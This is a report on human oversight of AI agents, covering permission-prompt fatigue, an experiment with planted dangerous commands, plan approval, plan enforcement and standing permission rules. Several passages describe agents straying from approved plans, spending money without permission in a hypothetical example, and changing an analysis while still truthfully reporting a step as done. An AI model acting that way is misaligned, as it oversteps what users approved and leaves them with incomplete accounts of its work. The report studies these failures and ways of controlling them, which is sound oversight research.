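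The evidence for overload was stronger. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also lower among clinicians who got more repeat reminders about the same patient, which rarely contain new information. The number of patients they saw made no difference. The study was observational, so clinicians who got many reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients.

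These results partly conflict with the app-store experiment, where attention faded with only five warnings a day. Perhaps clinicians who already got thousands of alerts a year had little attention left to lose when a new one appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

For agents, the two explanations call for different fixes. If repetition itself dulls attention, varying the prompt's appearance or giving people a rest from it should help. If the problem is too many pointless prompts, the software has to show fewer of them.

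### Rare dangers are easy to miss

Even a fresh and willing reviewer has trouble finding something that almost never appears. Psychologists study this with search tasks, such as finding a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage test in which the share of targets people missed quadrupled when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

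People might miss rare targets because they get worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they need more evidence before they call something a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to distinguish these explanations. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing there", by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from harmless objects didn't reliably change. The true shift in willingness is probably smaller, because larger studies tended to find smaller shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

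Teaching users to recognize dangerous commands may therefore do little good, because they usually know how already. The app-store quiz also suggests this. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. It is based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time.

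Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies that told people after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Using an agent probably has a similar effect, because each time the user approves a command and nothing bad happens, the next approval comes a little more easily. But reading a command differs from scanning a picture, and few of the search studies used targets rarer than 1%, though dangerous prompts may well be that rare.

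### A no means more work

Refusing an action takes more work than clicking "allow" and getting the task done. The user has to explain what was wrong, wait for the agent to try another way, or do the step by hand. For example, a user who won't let the agent share their passport number with an airline has to type it in themselves. This extra work would push people towards approving actions even if they read every request in full.

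Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. The study warns against treating a long run of approvals as a sign of trust, since the person may just have needed to keep working. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary pay less attention to its approval requests. Their quick approvals are less worrying, provided they really are watching.

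Many people turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports can't show how often automatic approval causes damage, since nobody files a report when it goes well. They do show that approving each action can fail because users turn the prompts off, as well as because they approve carelessly.

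### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published the most direct test so far of whether people notice a harmful action. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what was being evaluated. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

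Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to Claude Code's automated reviewer, which blocked 937 (89%). The published figures are enough to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

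If a person and the automated reviewer had worked together, with either able to stop a command, they would have caught 943, six more than the reviewer alone and 800 more than the person alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the research on habituation, but testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Some may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts, as Böhme and Köpsell's users apparently were. Others may not have understood the command, or not have cared what happened to a test machine. If so, a break every 50 prompts would at best bring the refusal rate back to about 17%.

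Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, which could explain some of the decline. With one command per tester, the experiment also can't show whether a careful minority would catch nearly every such command or everyone would catch one occasionally.

The setting could have distorted the result in either direction. Testers had no code of their own to lose and were being paid to get through a task, so they may have been more careless than people working on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

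Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which helps, but Anthropic doesn't report how often each side refused ordinary commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. In a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed out that the automated reviewer still let 11% through.

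Given these limits, people might do much better than 13.6% on their own projects. But the limits would have to distort the results a great deal to account for a gap of 75 percentage points, at least for commands as plainly dangerous as these.

Evidence from real projects is less direct. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub who repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI agents. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

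The agents may have been writing better code by then, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality. But they found that approval followed a reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, whereas better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. Approval of code written by humans in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Habituation is probably part of the explanation, but these people were judging finished work, and even late in the period they approved less than half of it. Permission prompts are much smaller requests, and people approve nearly all of them.

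### What a 97% approval rate can't show

The planted commands support Anthropic's suspicion that many users approve actions by reflex. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users isn't good evidence of this, because careful reviewers can approve just as often.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts, five of them dangerous, and four people review them in different ways.

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused (of 5) | Harmless prompts refused (of 995) | Approval rate |
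|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and refuses only what is dangerous | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Reads everything and also refuses 25 harmless actions they don't want | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 prompts at random | 0.15 on average | 29.85 on average | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Two of these people approve exactly 97% of prompts, but one catches every danger while the other would catch about one danger for every seven such batches. The person with perfect judgement has a higher approval rate than either. Counting approvals therefore doesn't show who is catching the dangers. That requires knowing which prompts were dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant some.

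At the detection rates from the experiment, a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands would approve 4.3 of the five in the same 1,000 prompts on average, and would have roughly an even chance of approving all five. An automated reviewer that catches 89% would approve about one dangerous command for every two batches of 1,000 prompts. Both calculations assume that one miss doesn't make the next more likely.

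How often doctors click past alerts can be a misleading measure of how careless they are. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care doctors overrode a smaller share of alerts, about 60%. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 doctors who overrode alerts most, and judged almost a third inappropriate. The two studies judged overrides differently, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but on this evidence the doctors who overrode a larger share of alerts were not the more careless ones.

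Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The plan rejections show that users are willing to say no. But people can reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so the gap doesn't show that they should have refused more prompts.

### Whether fewer prompts would restore attention

The software could ask less often and choose its questions better. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions run, asking about risky ones and forbidding some outright. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which reviewed the available designs in May, found that asking only about risky actions was the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security. No product used it at the time. ChatGPT has since moved in that direction by automatically approving low-risk actions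 in connected apps.

Some experiments support the idea. Vance and colleagues describe a study by Bravo-Lillo and others that varied how often people saw the same dialog before its content changed. More frequent exposure cut the share who noticed the change at once to a third. Overnight recovery in the scanner study also suggests that a break from prompts helps somewhat.

The evidence from medicine is weaker than it first appears. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant drug alerts. But the rate could have fallen without pharmacists paying more attention. If half of the alerts were useless and pharmacists had overridden all of them, removing that half would by itself have produced the same drop.

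*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* summarises a comparison of two hospitals with a more dramatic result. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software ranked alerts by severity, and 34% where it didn't. A rate of 100% is suspicious, and may mean that the software didn't let clinicians override the most severe alerts. If so, the rate reflects that restriction and isn't evidence about attention.

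Showing people fewer prompts isn't enough on its own, either. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but let more overreach through.

Better selection would also help by making dangerous prompts less rare. Suppose a filter cuts the 1,000 prompts to 50 and keeps all five dangerous ones. One prompt in ten is then dangerous instead of one in 200, and reading them all at ten seconds each takes about eight minutes instead of nearly three hours. One in ten still counts as rare in the search experiments, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets at that rate or below. But for permission prompts, missing 40% would be much better than missing 86%.

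The filter will mistake some dangerous actions for harmless ones and let them run without asking the user. Suppose it misses one of the five dangerous actions. A user who catches 13.6% of dangerous prompts would have stopped an average of 0.68 of the original five. To stop as many of the remaining four, the user has to catch 17%, about what Anthropic's testers managed early in their sessions. The filter could still make people safer if shorter lists made them attentive enough to catch more than that, but none of these studies measured whether they would.

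Other remedies from search research have mostly disappointed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including a forced delay before people could answer. This is discouraging for products that grey out the "allow" button for a few seconds. Planting extra targets did work. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, in which a red circle marked the T after the student answered. Half of these added displays contained a T for one group, and all of them did for the other.

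Airport screening software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener straight away that the image was a test. An agent could likewise show the user an invented dangerous request now and then, and reveal that it was a test after the user answers. Unlike a steady run of harmless approvals, these tests would suggest to the user that danger is fairly common.

The method adds prompts for people who already have too many, and in earlier work, bursts of frequent targets with feedback also made people raise more false alarms. Becker and colleagues also found that planted targets help less when they don't resemble the real ones. When students had to look for both a T and an O, planting mostly Ts helped them find Ts but did much less for Os. Dangerous actions vary far more than two letters do, so a user who has practiced on planted deletions might still approve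 a payment to the wrong account.

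## Approving a whole plan before work starts

A user who approves a plan answers one request at the start, before routine prompts have dulled their attention. The user can accept the plan, edit it, or reject it and explain what is wrong. After a rejection, the agent usually drafts another plan. Once the user agrees, the agent works through the steps without asking about each one.

Some products combine plan approval with other checks. Devin, a programming agent, has users approve or comment on its plan first and review the finished code changes later, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a plan preview followed by a separate confirmation for any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that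 approval of single actions is already showing strain, and lists plan review among the other forms of oversight.

### What a plan shows and what it leaves open

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. On the conference trip, a prompt to cancel a hotel room looks alarming by itself but sensible beside a line about booking another hotel for the same nights. Reading the calendar and emailing the organisers are each harmless alone, but a plan that puts one straight after the other lets the user see that calendar details may end up in the email.

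A plan also shows the order of the steps. If the plan cancels the old room before booking the new one, the user can move the cancellation to the end. Someone who approves actions one at a time sees the cancellation first and has to guess whether a booking will follow.

The planning stage is also the easiest time to choose a less intrusive way of doing the task. The agent could find the conference dates by opening the invitation or by searching the whole mailbox. A system that grants each plan only the permissions it needs would still allow the mailbox search, because that plan needs access to the whole mailbox. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes comparing all the plans that would do the job well enough. The agent first looks for one that fits within the permissions it already has, and asks separately for any others.

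Plans leave out amounts, recipients and wording, so someone who approves one agrees to a fairly loose description. Many plans are vague only because the agent wrote them before looking anything up, and agents could fill in much of the missing detail before asking for approval. For example, comparing flights and hotels has no outside effects, so an agent could do that first and then present a plan that names the airline, the hotel and their prices.

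Unexpected changes are harder to plan for, because an agent that misses one can't tell the user that the plan is out of date. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) had agents book a clinic appointment using a mailbox, a calendar and a booking site. After the agent had read where a session would take place, the site moved the session without announcing it. Claude Opus 5 got none of 16 bookings right. It got two right when reminded to check the original record and given a link to it, and 15 when the confirmation page displayed the new location. In a similar test with insurance claims, the same model checked the changed policy without prompting and got all ten right. These results make it hard to predict which changes an agent will miss.

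Agents also make choices that are too detailed to appear in a plan. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dropping incomplete records from a data set, which changes the group of people the analysis describes. An agent could do this and still truthfully report that it had completed the step "analyse the survey data".

### Six tasks, with and without the user

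*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much people add at each stage. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks or produced several low-quality plans. Each person did six simulated everyday tasks with an agent that drafted a plan and then carried it out. About half could rewrite, add, delete or split steps in the plan before work began. Separately, about half could check and correct each action during the work. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

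Three of the tasks show the pattern. The figures are the share of attempts that ended with a correct result.

| Task | No involvement | Checked actions only | Edited plan only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Weekday alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan, error during the work) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

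In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions in one numbered step, and the software turned each step into a single action, so the agent bought the euros but never sold the dollars. Splitting the step in two solved the problem, but only about one in nine of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result. People who could only check actions could not add the missing sale.

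The alarm task began with a correct plan, and people who could edit it made it worse. Across all the tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Some complained that the plans were far too detailed, so they may have removed details the agent needed. Participants also earned a small bonus for each good plan, which may have encouraged them to look for something to change.

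In the Japan task, the plan was sound and included a step for the user to choose between several routes, but the agent picked the wrong route itself. Participants couldn't have prevented this by editing the plan beforehand, but when they checked the agent's actions, the success rate rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. More than three-quarters of attempts still failed, even though participants could work out the correct route from the task description in front of them.

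Averaged over all six tasks, the four groups got between 47% and 56% of results right, and the differences were too small to be reliable. Taking part in planning made people feel more frustrated, hurried and mentally stretched.

#### Trusting good and bad plans alike

He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. Half of the plans had flaws. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, and so all saw the same ones, the published averages work out to 87% trust for both flawed and sound plans. Measured by the gap between those two rates, these participants showed no ability to tell flawed plans from sound ones. One participant who could edit the plans wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

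That result is a little unfair to the participants. In a credit card task, the researchers rated the plan as flawed, but the agent still got the right result in 78% of attempts without any help, so people who trusted that plan were often right. The flaw in the currency plan was also very hard to notice when reading it as ordinary English, because both transactions were there. To spot it, participants had to remember from a tutorial that one step meant one action. Still, plan approval has a real weakness here, because users approve a text and the software then runs something derived from it. He and colleagues suggest showing the agent's expected action beside each step.

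The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now badly outdated. Even with a perfect plan, it got about a third of its results wrong, nearly half of them because it failed to produce a valid action. Current agents make that kind of mistake far less often. The findings about people should stay relevant for longer. As agents improve, more of their plans will resemble the one for the alarms, which editing could only make worse, and flawed plans will be rarer and so probably easier to miss.

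### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as evidence that they examine plans more closely.

People may review plans more carefully than individual actions, but the size of the gap in rejection rates is weak evidence of this. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. Suppose someone objects to 3% of steps, whether the steps appear in a plan or in separate prompts. If they reject every plan with at least one objectionable step, they will reject about 39% of 16-step plans without examining each step any more closely. Real objections tend to cluster in the same plans, which would lower that figure, but many programming plans have more than 16 steps, which would raise it.

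Rejecting a plan before work starts is also less disruptive than rejecting a prompt, which interrupts work already under way. People probably ask for plans mostly when a task is large or unclear, and the first proposal is more likely to be wrong on such tasks.

Anthropic gives no reasons for the rejections, so nearly all of them could be requests for a different approach. Hiding a harmful step in a plan would show how many people notice it. Anthropic ran a similar test of permission prompts, using a dangerous command, but reports none for plans. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted good and bad plans equally, which gives some reason to expect that many people would miss the harmful step. However, programmers reading plans for their own projects know far more about what should be in them than those participants did.

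### Planning together

If most rejections are requests for changes, a yes-or-no choice works poorly for plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, identifies joint planning as one of four kinds of oversight work. Developers draft plans with the agent, refine their instructions over several rounds, or give the agent part of a solution to start from.

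Two research prototypes build this into the interface. Magentic-UI, from Microsoft, shows the plan as a list the user can edit before the agent starts work in a web browser. Cocoa puts the plan into a document and lets the user assign each step to the agent or to themselves. Assigning steps would have suited the trip to Japan, where the user should have chosen the route. It would also let the conference traveller handle the cancellation themselves and leave everything else to the agent.

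The experiment with six tasks suggests two more features. Participants asked for an undo button, which might have saved some of the alarm plans. One also wanted to test a plan, look at the result and then return to the plan. The software locked the plan as soon as work began, so a user who noticed during the work that the second currency transaction was missing could not fix it.

### How closely agents follow plans

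In most agents, the plan is just text that the model can read while it works. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as advisory. The study examined 21,120 runs in which programming agents built on four models tried to fix reported bugs. The standard plan had four stages: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. This plan came from the agent's built-in instructions, so no user had approved it.

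The models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but left stages out. When the researchers moved the fix ahead of the reproduction stage, Devstral-small often kept to the old order. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models. One likely reason is that a long session buries the plan under error messages and file contents. This is a milder version of what Summer Yue believed had happened to her instruction about deleting emails.

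Departures from the plan were not always mistakes. Some agents that followed the plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then got stuck trying to pass it. The same models, when given no plan, skipped the test and fixed the bug. But all four models fixed fewer bugs overall without a plan.

Liu and colleagues' compliance score combines three fractions:

- **Coverage** is the share of planned stages that the agent carried out.
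- **Order** is the share that it started in the right sequence.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned stages divided by that number plus any unplanned kinds of activity.

The score is the cube root of coverage, order and fidelity multiplied together. It is useful for studying programming agents, but it doesn't measure whether the agent stayed within a user's permission. Suppose the conference plan has five stages. An agent that does everything in order but forgets to file the receipts gets 0.8 for coverage, 0.8 for order and 1 for fidelity, for a score of 0.86. An agent that completes all five stages but also buys an unrequested lounge pass gets 1, 1 and 0.83, for a higher score of 0.94, even though it spent money without permission.

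Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then carry them out. A run passed if the agent completed every step in the declared order, however many extra actions it took in between. On three of the four sets of tasks, 12% to 45% of runs passed. On the fourth, which involved using websites, 42% to 68% passed. Runs with longer plans passed less often. With one model on another set of web tasks, the pass rate fell from 32% for plans of four or five steps to 4% for plans of more than ten.

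These figures probably exaggerate how often agents ignore their plans. An agent that got stuck halfway also failed the test, and two people who judged a sample of runs by hand agreed only weakly. The models were also less capable than the best commercial ones. But the test was too lenient for judging consent, because it ignored extra actions such as the lounge pass.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) presents an earlier method for scoring adherence, in which a model judges each step against the initial plan and any later replans. This avoids penalising an agent for adapting sensibly. But if the user approved only the first plan, an agent that rewrites it and follows the new version has still gone beyond what the user agreed to.

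Over short stretches, agents follow plans closely. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents pairs of plans that differed only in which of two things to look up first. In shopping tasks, one model looked up the first item in 91% of runs when the plan put it first, and in fewer than 1% when the plan put the other item first. But the plan stayed in view throughout, and the test ended at the first relevant lookup. The rest of the evidence suggests that agents follow plans less closely as the task gets longer.

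### Turning a plan into a limit

Software can enforce a plan instead of relying on the model to remember it, and researchers differ on how tightly it should do so.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan before the agent uses any tool. The agent writes its plan in a small programming language, and a verification program then tries to prove that every possible path through it obeys a set of rules. One rule might require an airline's agent to check, before cancelling a reservation, whether the customer has already flown. If the plan allows a cancellation without that check, the verifier rejects it and gives the agent feedback on what to repair.

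During the work, a separate monitor checks each action against the same rules. When it blocks one, the agent uses the plan to find another way to do the task. In tests on 207 tasks with four models, agents using Soteria never broke a rule, and they completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative.

That perfect record covers only the rules that people had written down and checked. By default, the agent may depart from the plan as long as no rule forbids what it does, so a lounge pass would be allowed unless someone had written a rule against it. Soteria also has a strict mode, which permits only the steps in the plan. The rules come from a company's written policies, so a version for personal agents would need some way to turn each user's approval into rules.

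*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) lets the agent add lookups when it lacks information, but doesn't let it add, remove or reorder the final actions that deliver the result. In the paper's example, a plan for getting weather forecasts grows from five actions to seven because the agent needs to look up another city and another date. On the conference trip, the same design would let the agent compare more airlines but not buy a lounge pass.

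*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) instead proposes fixing the boundaries and letting the agent change its steps within them. If a booking fails, an airline's agent could rebook or refund the customer within a set amount and time window, but it couldn't start working on another customer's account. This seems better for most personal tasks, because flights sell out and websites break. The user would approve the $900 limit, the dates, and the companies that may receive money or passport details, but wouldn't need to approve how the agent finds the hotel.

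An approval can also go out of date while the plan stays the same. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes runs that follow every rule but carry "an approval the case has outgrown." Its controller compares the approval with the current facts just before the agent acts.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this furthest with a system called EffectMatch. Each approval applies once, to one version of the plan under specific conditions. If a manager approves paying an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval lapses. EffectMatch also checks the results. It makes a change provisionally where the database allows, lists everything that changed, and cancels all the changes if the list differs from the approved result. In one example, marking an invoice as paid also triggers a notification that nobody had approved, so EffectMatch reverses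 both. On 206 business tasks, it accepted every correct run and stopped every incorrect change that the researchers tried.

The method is less useful for booking a trip. Software can't take back an email or a payment once another company has received it, so EffectMatch can then only stop the agent from continuing. Somebody also has to state the correct result exactly in advance. That is easy for an invoice that should change from "pending" to "paid", but a user who asks for a hotel doesn't yet know which one it will be.

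### When the agent should ask again

Suppose the user has approved a plan that names a $430 flight and a $390 hotel, with a combined limit of $900. If every change to the plan needed new approval, the user would soon be back to approving single actions, but if no change did, the agent could rewrite the whole trip. The designs above suggest which changes should need approval.

| What happens during the work | Ask again? | Reason |
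|---|---|---|
| The agent compares prices at three more airlines | No | It only looks things up |
| The fare rises from $430 to $445 | No | The total is $835, within the limit |
| The approved hotel now costs $490 | Yes | The total would be $920 |
| The only flight left is a day earlier | Yes | The dates change and the user needs another night's hotel |
| The agent finds a $25 lounge pass | Yes | There is room in the budget, but the plan doesn't include it |
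| The hotel asks for a scan of the passport | Yes | A new recipient would get sensitive data |
| The old room turns out to be for a colleague | Yes | The user approved the cancellation on a mistaken assumption |
| The airline's payment page stops responding | Not yet | The agent should first find out whether the payment went through |

A strict reading of EffectMatch's approach would void the approval when the fare rose by $15. Approving ranges instead of exact figures avoids this, as long as the user sees the range. The payment page needs separate treatment because one approval covers one payment, and an agent that simply tries again could buy the ticket twice.

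The agent should look for an option within the existing approval before asking for more money or wider access, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* proposes. If the approved hotel now costs $490, which is over the limit, another one nearby may cost $400. Booking that one changes who gets paid, so the agent can go ahead only if the user approved any hotel within the limit rather than a particular hotel. The plan should state which of these the user is approving.

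When the agent has to ask, it should show what has changed since the user approved the plan and what it has already done. For example, it could say, "The hotel now costs $490, which takes the trip to $920. I have not yet paid for the flight." This is easier to answer than a revised plan that the user has to compare with the old one.

Some of these rules are much easier to enforce than others. Ordinary software can add up payments, check dates and compare a recipient with a list. But to recognise that the old room is for a colleague, the agent has to read the name on the booking and realise that it matters. In the clinic test, Claude Opus 5 usually missed a changed location even after a reminder to check.

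## Approving categories of action in advance

Unlike approval of a plan, a standing rule stays in force after the task ends, so it also covers actions in later tasks that the user hasn't thought of yet.

Software sorts each action an agent proposes into a category, such as spending money, then allows it, asks the user or blocks it, according to the user's rule for that category. Meta consent gives biobank donors a similar choice, and browser privacy signals let people send one refusal to every website they visit.

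Suppose the conference traveller has set "ask" for spending and private data, "allow" for sending messages and "never" for deleting. The agent asks about the flight, the hotel and the passport details, and emails the organisers without asking. Cancelling the old hotel room is harder to categorise. If it counts as deleting, the software blocks it. If it counts as spending, because the user may lose a deposit, the software asks. If it fits no category, the result depends on the software's default.

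### Where a standing rule can go wrong

A category may be too broad for one rule. Before the main task in his experiment, Yan asked participants to judge two examples from each of four categories. The spending examples were a small fee that the agent had to pay to finish a job and an optional pass that nobody had asked for. The 35 people who went on to set rules gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases. In those cases, neither "allow" nor "never" would have matched both of the person's answers.

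The software can also put an action in the wrong category. Yan's version reads a tool's name and description but not the details of each request, so a tool that can both read and delete files gets the same label whichever it is doing. It let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Passing doubtful cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This didn't help more because the model was usually confident when it was wrong. When Yan had the model sort ten difficult tools ten times each, five of them got different action labels on different runs, so two people with the same rule and tool could get different protection.

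Even a well-chosen rule applied to the right action can fail when circumstances change. Someone who lets an agent read their location to find a nearby restaurant may not want it to keep doing so all night. Phone makers faced this problem more than a decade ago, when they had to decide how much a single app permission should cover.

### Android asks once, at installation

Before installing an app, early versions of Android, Google's phone software, showed the user a list of all the permissions the app would get. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Accepting the list approved every later use of those permissions.

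*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people read and understood these lists. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. Only 17% of each group looked at the permissions. In the laboratory, 10 of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could judge didn't know the list existed. Another 10 knew about it but didn't look, and three of those said they used to look but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed such a list, so any one list was unlikely to stand out.

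Survey respondents also answered three questions each about what particular permissions allowed. Fewer than 3% got all three right. The scoring was strict, since an answer had to include every right option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers were at least partly correct. Android displayed the permission to make phone calls under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly answered that the app could place calls, but 27 thought it could charge purchases to their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect that many people read only the heading.

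A category such as "spend money" is much easier to understand than the name of a tool, but users have to work out for themselves what it includes. One person may think of shop purchases and forget about subscriptions or cancellation fees.

The lists did help a minority. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

### Android asks again, at first use

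From version 6, Android asked the user for permission when an app first tried to use something sensitive, such as the phone's location. It then applied the answer whenever the same app requested the same kind of data. Users could now see what the app was doing when they decided, but their answer also covered later requests made in quite different circumstances.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, had already shown how much those circumstances matter. They recorded how apps used protected data on the phones of 36 people, then interviewed them. At least 80% of them would have blocked at least one request, and overall they considered more than a third of requests invasive. Their decisions depended partly on whether the app was visible at the time. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* found that people who had seen an app use data after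 they tapped something did not then expect it to use the same data in the background, which is another reason why a first request is a poor guide to later ones.

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, a 2017 follow-up study by Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, logged about one sensitive request every six seconds on each phone, far too many to ask the owner about each one. About once a day, the phone showed its owner a prompt asking whether they would have allowed a request that had just happened. The researchers collected 4,224 answers from 131 people and worked out how often each way of asking would have produced the result the person wanted.

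| Way of asking | All participants | Those whose answers varied with context (47%) | Those who nearly always gave the same answer (53%) | Average prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | 25% | 44% | 6% | 0 |
| At first use | 85% | 64% | 93% | 12 |
| At first use, separately for visible and hidden apps | 83% | 64% | 93% | 16 |

The percentages are medians, and the prompt counts exclude the question at installation. Approval at installation did badly because it allowed everything, while participants wanted to refuse 60% of the requests. Approval at first use did much better, but mostly for the half of participants who would have given the same answer each time. For the other half, the first answer was wrong about a third of the time.

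The last row suggests that adding categories may not fix standing rules. Splitting each permission by whether the app was visible added about four prompts per person without improving accuracy, even though visibility influenced people's answers. The researchers turned instead to predicting each person's preferences from their past decisions.

The 85% is probably too high. Wijesekera and colleagues counted only requests that revealed sensitive data, but Android also prompted users about harmless ones, such as an app checking whether the phone had a location service. They cite earlier work in which 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive, so a user's lasting answer on a real phone may be a response to one of these harmless requests.

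### What people refuse on their own phones

Participants in that study knew their answers would not change anything, so they lost nothing by refusing. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded real decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, on their own phones, for 30 days. The participants refused 16.7% of about 36,000 requests. An earlier study of 157 people, *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, found a refusal rate of 16%.

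The drop from 60% to 17% has at least two likely causes. A real refusal can stop an app from working, and people gave this reason for a quarter of the permissions they granted. The studies also sampled different requests. More than half of the requests in the 2017 study were for the names of nearby wifi networks, which can reveal where a phone is, and many came from apps that weren't visible on screen. Real prompts often appear when a person has just tried to use a feature. Agents' prompts also arrive when the user wants something finished.

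People refused 26.9% of the requests they had not expected, compared with 12.2% of those they had. But they were bad at predicting what an app would ask for. Cao and colleagues asked them at installation which permissions they thought the app needed, and during the study the app never requested most of the permissions they named. A person who sets rules for an agent before its first task has to make a similar guess.

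Many people wanted to grant narrower permissions. They would have preferred 24% of the permissions they granted to be temporary. When Android 10 introduced an option to share location only while using the app, people chose it for two-thirds of the location permissions they granted.

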